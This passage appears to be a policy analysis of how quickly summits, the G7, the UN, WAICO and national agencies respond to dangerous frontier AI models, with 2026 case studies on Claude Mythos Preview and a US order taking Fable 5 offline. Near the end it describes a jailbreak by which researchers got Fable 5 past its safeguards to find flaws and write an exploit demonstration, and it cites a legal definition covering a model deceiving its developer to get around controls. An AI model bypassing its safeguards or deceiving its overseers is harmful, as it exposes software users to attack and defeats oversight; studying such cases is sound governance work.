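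The summits are slow to act partly because they have grown into large public events, which take a long time to organise. Switzerland declared its interest in hosting two years in advance, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates is already set to host the 2028 summit. A host with a fixed programme and thousands of guests can hardly bring the event forward because of a test result.

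The first two summits concentrated on safety, while the Paris summit was largely about investment and economic opportunity. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris closing statement. The Swiss organisers have chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", which could cover both safety and economic opportunity.

Summits speed up decisions mainly by serving as deadlines for other bodies. G7 leaders published the Hiroshima code two days before the Bletchley summit and said in the same statement that they looked forward to the summit. The OECD opened its reporting form to companies three days before the Paris summit. The timing doesn't prove that either summit sped up the work, but officials who want something to announce have a strong reason to finish beforehand. These deadlines help with slow projects such as codes and reporting forms, but do little to speed up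 the response to a finding that emerges two months after a summit.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 26 July 2025, at the opening of an AI conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 355 days after the proposal, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

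That is fast for a new intergovernmental organisation. The General Assembly took almost as long, 338 days, to get from promising an AI panel to agreeing on its terms, and the panel is a much smaller undertaking. China had some of the advantages of a G7 presidency. It was both proposer and host, and it had a date to aim for, since the ceremony took place on the eve of the following year's conference. It also didn't need the agreement of governments that disliked the idea, because they could stay away.

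The signatories of the treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the founding members include ten African and twelve Asian countries. Before the ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

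Some experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe dismissed WAICO as being for show, with no clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The point about Africa is weak because African countries made up a third of the founders. The lack of clear commitments is a bigger problem. Signatories also usually have to ratify a treaty before the organisation it creates can start work. It is still unknown how fast WAICO could respond to a dangerous model.

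### Whether small groups are faster

The G7's code took 162 days and the General Assembly's resolution on the AI panel took 221 days of negotiation, which suggests that smaller groups have an advantage. The gap is wider when measured to the first published reports. Companies published their first Hiroshima reports 403 days after ministers asked for a way to monitor the code, while the UN panel published its first report 647 days after governments promised to create it. But these were different tasks, and it is easier to get companies to describe their own policies than to get forty scientists to agree on a report.

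The UN General Assembly negotiated its first AI resolution in three months, about half the time the G7 took over its Hiroshima code, so the number of members matters less than one might think. The quickest decisions in all these bodies had a limited purpose and began with an existing draft. The OECD's new definition, the Assembly's first resolution and the Hiroshima code all fit this description to some extent. The Hiroshima reporting form had neither advantage at the start, and the seven governments spent almost a year on it.

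American companies set all thirteen capability records between September 2024 and June 2026. A G7 agreement that included the United States would therefore cover the developers most likely to find a new dangerous capability, even though the G7 has few members. This makes the G7 a reasonable place to discuss delaying a release, or limiting a capability to a few companies until software makers have fixed the flaws it exposes.

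The G7 has much less influence over the open-weight deadline, because the leading open-weight models come from China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. If the G7 had started writing a new code on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and worked as fast as it did in 2023, it would have finished 19 days after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, and Z.ai would have had no part in the code. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* also limits participation according to the country where an organisation is based. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek had promised to use the revised form.

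China's absence from the G7 matters less when the response is defensive. G7 governments don't need China's permission to warn their own banks and hospitals, or to get software companies to patch a flaw. A small group whose members trust each other with sensitive details could be better for this work than a large one, especially if a leak would help attackers.

Texts that small groups write can also gain support outside those groups. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI Principles, leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. Japan started a Friends Group for the Hiroshima process in May 2024, and 66 countries and regions belonged to it by March 2026. But spreading a principle is easier than sharing a test result, because a government can endorse a sentence about safety without learning anything secret or asking a company to give something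 up.

Many countries seem unwilling to choose between the American and Chinese groupings. Brunei and Vietnam joined the Friends Group in 2024 and signed the WAICO agreement in 2026. Brazil took part in discussions at the G7 summit in June 2026 and signed with China a month later. Such countries could pass a warning from one side to the other, but they do not control the leading developers. WAICO includes China, which has authority over Z.ai and DeepSeek, but not the United States, which has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic. The reverse is true of the G7. Both governments have attended the AI summits and signed the Bletchley declaration, but the next summit is not until June 2027.

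## Agencies and institutes that can act within days

National governments can act much faster alone than they do together in the UN or the G7, because they have staff who can test a model and the legal power to give companies orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Finding out about the danger is often the slow part of a national agency's response. Most laws that require companies to report quickly apply to accidents and attacks, while a worrying test result may reach officials only if the company chooses to share it.

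### Early access in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for examining models before release. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides using classified tests of cyber capability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to "other trusted partners".

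The 30 days end when partners get the model, so officials may have longer than that before the public gets it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners 13 days before its full release. If the government had received it 30 days before the partners did, officials would have had 43 days before the full release, and 35 days would have remained after a finding on the eighth day. The longest documented window for an outside tester is 28 days.

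But 30 days is a maximum, and developers don't have to take part. The order also expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials can therefore use this system to learn of a finding and verify it, but they need the developer's consent or another law to delay a release. The classified tests measure only cyber capability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a pathogen.

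The order also gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. This work can continue after a model's release. If it succeeds, it could reduce the damage from a rival or open-weight model that American officials cannot control.

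White House staff went over the administration's finished testing framework with companies on 4 August, 63 days after the order, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). By comparison, the G7 and the OECD needed 329 days for a reporting form. The White House had no other government to persuade, and it avoided a public debate by showing the text only to participating companies.

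The Commerce Department has its own testers at CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the centre access to their models. The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements provide for joint research and evaluations before release, but they don't give the centre power to stop a release.

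By October the government had renamed the US center for AI safety the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its small staff is a serious limit when the three leading American companies release a new top model about every 16 days.

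The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Having fewer layers between testers and decision-makers should speed up decisions. But critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes, which would make a faster route to the president of little use.

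On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk made a further promise by signing an accord with President Trump. The accord, named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), calls for stronger internal controls and independent audits. A committee of each company's own board will evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A board that reads them carefully may catch a problem sooner, but the government could still be the last to learn of it. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

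### Export controls

US export-control law covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by writing to a single company, and the requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. In August 2022 it used this method to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so an order can restrict transfers within the country.

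Once officials are convinced of a danger, they can decide on a restriction and put it into effect within hours. They can require any American developer to restrict only foreigners' access, so an American criminal could keep using the model unless the company withdrew it from everyone. The rules generally exempt published software and technology, so officials would have to act before a company released a model's weights.

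They have even less control over foreign developers. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. That made it harder for the company to buy American technology, but Z.ai still built GLM-5.3 and published its weights in August 2026.

### The EU's AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a model with more than 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will do so. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice could arrive months before release. However, the requirement is based on the amount of computation, so the Commission may be notified before anyone knows what the model can do.

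Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise to send a report on each model's risks to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, though in some cases a company can submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials who wait for this report will miss the public-release deadline. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, from the legal publication Lawfare. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it.

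The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission. A company that refuses such a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", its term for talks between its specialists and the company's. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office may use its formal powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns. Starting with talks is sensible when a risk report is unclear, but in an emergency they could use up the time available unless the office sets a deadline.

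The AI Office's formal powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so there is little past practice. Under the Act, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before officials impose a measure, though they can skip this step in urgent cases. If the evaluation took eight days, as AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.5 did, and the company then had two weeks to respond, the AI Office would need at least 22 days after getting access. That is too slow for most launches, but quicker than the rival in eleven of the twelve measured cases. If officials skipped the response step, the total would be close to eight days.

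A panel of 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the office can respond with its formal powers. The experts can also ask the Commission to demand information they need from a company. The UN's panel can do neither. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the EU panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, so an employee could report a problem on the day they find it.

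The AI Office is therefore one of the few bodies that can complete all four steps of a response. It can bind American and Chinese companies that put models on the EU market, but only for that market, so a company could obey a European withdrawal order and keep selling the model in Brazil.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Several laws and codes set reporting deadlines much shorter than anything in the G7 or OECD texts. The EU deadlines below come from the Code of Practice and start when a company learns that its model was involved. California's come from SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's from the RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. China's rules cover cybersecurity in general.

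| Place | What a company must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU | A death | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
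| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| China | Major cybersecurity incident at critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| China | Major cybersecurity incident at most other companies | 4 hours |
| China | Security flaw in a company's own product | 2 days |

Nearly all of these deadlines start with an event in the outside world, such as a death or a power station failure. Neither had happened when Anthropic's testers saw Claude Mythos Preview break into browsers in early 2026. A company in that position could meet every deadline in the table without telling any government what it had found.

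SB 53 comes closest to covering test results. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception significantly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer that made a finding just after sending one summary could wait about 90 days to include it in the next. In four of the twelve measured cases, a rival caught up within that time.

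The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the federal government, which would help federal officials who had heard nothing from the company. It cannot test a model or order a developer to withdraw one. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the only ones subject to the law's strictest duties. New York's law also speeds up notice but gives the state no way to stop a release.

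Congress could weaken both laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. A single national deadline would be simpler, but overriding the state deadlines without replacing them would remove the only firm domestic reporting deadlines for American developers.

### Registration and emergencies in China

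Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion in mainland China have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A separate rule on algorithms gives officials 30 working days to process a complete application. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China approves major chatbots before the public can use them. It can therefore block a Chinese model's domestic release, a power that the American order expressly does not create.

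Registration is less helpful against the dangers that concern other countries. The security assessments have focused on what a model tells Chinese users, including political content. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company that only posts weights for foreign programmers may not need approval. Officials have many other ways to pressure a Chinese company. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights probably gave the government enough time to intervene if it had wanted to.

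China's deadline for reporting software flaws could give its government early notice of a model's cyber capability. If a model found dozens of serious flaws in a Chinese company's products, the company would have to report them to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. A government can use such reports for attack as well as defence, and Microsoft argued in 2022 that China's rule might help state hackers stockpile flaws. Other governments are also tempted to use reports for attack, which is one reason companies hesitate to report quickly.

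### The network of institutes

Ten governments already have a group for comparing test methods, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

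The network ran its first joint test between October and November 2024. Testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that they met weekly and recorded how choices such as prompt wording affected the results. Anyone had been able to download the model since July, so the exercise gave the testers practice in working together but could not have warned anyone before the release.

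Nine members of the network took part in a later test of whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member except the United States. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, which examined whether AI agents might leak private data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The Australian government published its pages on the two exercises 157 days apart. At that pace, the network would run about two joint tests a year.

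These exercises should still help in an emergency. An institute that knows how its partners set up a test can accept their result without repeating it, which could save the three to eight days that AISI has spent testing some models. But the members would need compatible tests for dangerous capabilities, and the 2024 exercise showed how many small choices they would have to agree on.

The network's stated purpose is to develop recognised methods of measuring and evaluating AI, and its recent work fits this. UK AISI (2026) reports that members discussed the science of evaluation with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in 2026. In a best-practice document published in July, NAAIMES (2026) stressed the need for skilled outside evaluators. A member with an urgent finding can also phone the others the same day, but the network has no authority to make a developer release the results or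 to bind a company or government. It can help with verification and, if a member volunteers the information, with notice.

In late 2024 two members, the American and British institutes, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. Both governments then had first-hand results and did not need to rely on a developer's claims, or each other's. This is much faster than convening ten members, but it depends on the developer giving both institutes access. AISI was excluded from the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, which shows how easily such an arrangement can fail.

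### The United States and China

A warning between Washington and Beijing could matter more than one between allies, because the two governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva 181 days later, on 14 May 2024. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle is useful, but it does not provide a procedure for reporting a dangerous model.

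The United States and China have faster means of contact. Their defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, and a 2015 agreement on cybercrime provided for a hotline. A call can deliver notice within an hour if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Relations over AI were also poor in the second half of 2026, and Tanner and colleagues described a "widening US-China divide" at that summer's meetings.

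Even if a warning gets through, the other side has to believe it. On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists might attack concerts there, and American officials warned the Russian government privately. President Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail. Gunmen attacked a concert hall on 22 March and killed more than 140 people. Chinese officials might see an American warning about an open-weight model as an attempt to hold back a competitor, and American officials might suspect the same of a Chinese warning about Claude.

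A test transcript that convinced Chinese officials that a model could break into banks might also teach their hackers how to do it. The best subjects for a quick warning are probably dangers from criminals and terrorists, which both governments want to stop, and flaws in software that both countries use. A sender could name the software that needs a patch without explaining how the model found the flaw. The channel would still only deliver the warning, and each government would have to verify it, decide what to do and act on its own.

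### Countries left uninformed or cut off

Fast action by one government can leave others worse informed. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Foreign officials who relied on those reports to learn about models now depend on US officials choosing to brief them.

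The framework for early access is also secret. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that later that autumn the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Classifying the tests is defensible because the details could help attackers, but it is harder to justify leaving allies unsure whether they may receive a warning.

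Export controls can also cut other countries off from the model itself. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the June directive as covering "any foreign national". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes such measures as moving decisions about access out of open politics and into national security. Companies and the US government then make these decisions case by case, and other governments have little say even when their hospitals and banks are at risk.

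Some critics think this will also hurt the United States. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that every unpredictable pause pushes foreign customers towards Chinese models. Lawfare argues similarly and notes that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. Both countries began this work in 2025, before the 2026 directive. Price and the freedom to modify open models can explain their choices, but a sudden loss of access would give later customers another reason to do the same.

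Lawfare also warns that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the American labs' engineers out of the labs' best models, since up to 70% of the technical staff at leading labs were born abroad. That overstates the number affected, because some of them have become American citizens. But losing even a fifth of the staff who build a model's safeguards would make it harder to make the model safe.

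National action can protect other countries. If an American agency finds a flaw in a web browser and the maker patches it, users in Nairobi get the same update as users in Ohio. Restricting a dangerous model also denies it to criminals who might attack people abroad. Other countries are more exposed when they rely on systems that no one else uses, such as a national tax database or an old power grid. American testers are unlikely to examine those systems, and local engineers can't use the restricted model to find the flaws. The engineers have perhaps four months to find them with weaker tools before an open-weight model catches up.

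## Who acted on Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026, and how fast

Between April and August 2026, governments twice had to respond to worrying findings about Anthropic's models. In April, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws, and the G7 took 42 days to publish a text referring to such models. In June, the US government forced a related model, Claude Fable 5, offline about a day after officials received a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

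### The first weeks after Mythos Preview

The table shows the number of days from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It includes two releases by other developers because they are relevant to the rival and open-weight deadlines.

| Date | Day | Who | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned the heads of the biggest American banks |
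| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada | Discussed the model with major banks and the finance department |
| 16 April | 9 | G7 finance ministers | Met in Washington and did not mention AI in the official summary |
| 23 April | 16 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.5, a possible match in cyber capability |
| 29 April | 22 | Canada's bank supervisor | Emailed company executives |
| 19 May | 42 | G7 finance ministers | Said that experts were mapping AI-related cyber risks |
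| 17 June | 71 | G7 leaders | Asked ministers to discuss the risks further |
| 1 July | 85 | UN scientific panel | Published its preliminary report |
| 28 August | 143 | Chair of the Financial Stability Board | Asked G20 governments to support safe model releases |
| About 28 August | 143 | Z.ai | Published the weights of GLM-5.3 |

American officials knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions "ongoing discussions" with them about the model's uses in attack and defence. This may explain how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, could meet the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. The two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the danger and were protecting their systems. It also helped that many of the bankers were already in Washington for a lobby group meeting, according to Bloomberg's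 *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

Canada's meeting followed on the Friday of the same week, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). The Bank of Canada used an existing forum, the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, whose members include the finance department and the major banks. A spokesperson told Karadeglija (2026) that its purpose was to "share information and perspectives". Officials in both countries could move this fast because they were talking to their own banks and had no text to negotiate.

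Anthropic made the most practical early response. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to look for flaws in important software. It also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain such software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so defenders had started work before most governments knew of the threat. By 7 April, programmers had patched a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video.

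It is less clear who decided to withhold the model. Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the decision as its own and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely. Both accounts may be true. If Hassett's account is true, the United States got a developer to delay a release without issuing an order.

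Finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington the following week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, said that people had talked about Mythos a fair amount on the sidelines but that nobody yet knew its full implications. Lord (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* that Canada's finance minister called it a "test case" for how governments react to new technologies. The G7 ministers also met there on 16 April. The French finance ministry (2026), which chaired the meeting, published a summary that covers the Middle East, critical minerals and Ukraine but not AI. Ministers may well have discussed the model in private, but the summary records no joint decision about it.

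Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), acted before the G7 did. It emailed company executives on 29 April, according to Reuters. In a bulletin the same month, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OSFI named Mythos Preview and warned that companies' procedures for patching software and handling incidents might not cope with the volume.

### The wording of the international texts

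G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 May, and the G7 (2026) published their communiqué the next day. They reported that the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which works on the security of the financial sector, was "undertaking additional efforts to map cybersecurity risks and opportunities" related to AI. The group would also share more information and identify best practices "where appropriate". It had evidently already begun the work, so the ministers were endorsing it more than ordering it. They set no date for the results, although in the same communiqué they looked forward to an OECD tax report by the end of 2026 and announced a workshop on private credit for the second half of the year.

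The G7 leaders met in Évian four weeks later and adopted much the same instruction. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked the cyber experts to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", again "as appropriate", but left out the mapping of risks. They asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI. The main change was that the leaders wanted technology companies in the discussion and more contact between cybersecurity agencies and other G7 groups. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders would have officials assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, which is firmer than what the leaders wrote.

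At the same summit, the leaders promised more than €1 billion in emergency aid against an Ebola outbreak, according to Macron (2026), *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. Lack of time therefore does not explain the vague wording. People were already ill with Ebola, and governments know how to pay for vaccines and treatment. The harm from Mythos Preview might happen later, and governments had no agreed procedure for preventing it.

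The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Geneva dialogue the following week, where it was due to present its findings. The timing had little to do with Mythos Preview. The panel gave governments a shared account of the science but did not ask them to act on any particular model.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, regularly writes to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20. In April he named sovereign bond markets, asset valuations and private credit as three areas that needed closer monitoring (FSB, 2026). In June the board consulted on how financial firms should adopt AI. Members had worked on an "accelerated timeframe" and planned a final report for later in the year, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB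 sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026). The guidance does not cover how developers release AI.

Bailey focused on AI in his letter of 28 August, a departure from his previous two letters, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. He said frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and damage confidence across markets, especially because so many firms depend on the same few service providers. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) reports that he wanted governments worldwide to prioritise "safe and responsible model release and deployment". The FSB (2026) published the letter on 31 August and said it was still "looking at what steps it can take".

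*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) asked governments to act on how companies release models, which the G7 texts did not. The letter also went to the right countries, since the G20 includes both the United States and China. But finance ministers and central bankers have little say over when an AI company launches a product. The letter also came at about the time Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, so it was too late to influence that release.

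### Meetings already in the calendar

Officials prepared each of these international texts for a meeting that would have taken place anyway. The G7's finance ministers and leaders meet every spring or summer, the UN panel was due to report to a dialogue, and Bailey wrote for a G20 meeting in North Carolina. So the 42 and 71 days are a poor guide to how long the G7 usually takes. If Anthropic had announced the model on 18 June, the day after the Évian summit, finance ministers would normally have met next at the IMF's annual meetings in October, about four months later. The leaders' next regular summit would have been in 2027.

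The French presidency showed that a G7 chair can convene countries outside the usual format. On 11 June it held a video conference on global economic imbalances with the G7, several partner countries and China. Macron called the meeting unprecedented and said the G7 had not included China in this way for over 20 years. The meeting suggests that China can join some G7 discussions without being a member. But it followed months of preparation, including an expert report, so it does not prove that an emergency call about an AI model would be easy to arrange.

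Officials held talks within days but took weeks to issue written instructions. Two governments had spoken to their banks by day 3, Canada's supervisor wrote to companies on day 22, and on day 42 the G7 ministers published a communiqué that included a sentence about mapping risks. If GPT-5.5 was close enough to Mythos Preview to count as a match, a rival had caught up 26 days before the communiqué. If not, the ministers acted early enough, but nothing they asked for would have contained a dangerous capability. None of the international texts was binding on governments or companies.

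### The order to cut off Fable 5

The only binding act in these months came from the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the later dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Clock times are US Eastern.

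| When | What happened | Days since release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 | 0 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon phoned officials about a way around the safeguards | 2 |
| 12 June, early | Officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | 3 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | 3 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control directive reached Anthropic | 3 |
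| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access | 3 |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations | 17 |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 | 21 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | 22 |

Officials issued a binding order less than a day after Amazon's call, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. The G7 ministers, by comparison, met 41 days after the Mythos announcement. But the binding order still came three days after the public release. President Trump had signed the executive order on early access only a week before the release, and agencies had not yet designed the voluntary tests it called for.

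The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality.

### Two accounts of the bypass

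Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its restrictions, that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak gave access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called senior officials. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that officials would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

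Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When Anthropic later repeated the exercise more systematically, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

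Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending a system ask every day. Her opinion carries some weight, though Anthropic had given her the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

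On the narrow technical question, Anthropic has the better case. A false claim would have been risky, because Amazon and the government had the prompts and could run them on the other models. But the officials' wider worry had some basis. AISI's testers had partly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by launch, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Officials who received Amazon's report on a Thursday night could not have known immediately that it described something much smaller.

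### What the fast decision cost

Officials could have learned by the next day how Fable 5 compared with other models. Anthropic had already made that comparison when it published its statement that Friday, and CAISI could have done the same. Waiting a few more hours would have changed little, since the model had been public for three days. Neither Axios' account nor Anthropic's mentions a government test of the jailbreak before the order, so officials seem to have skipped verification or relied on Amazon for it.

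Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. After the order, Anthropic started work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
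- how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic found. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developers did the scoring.

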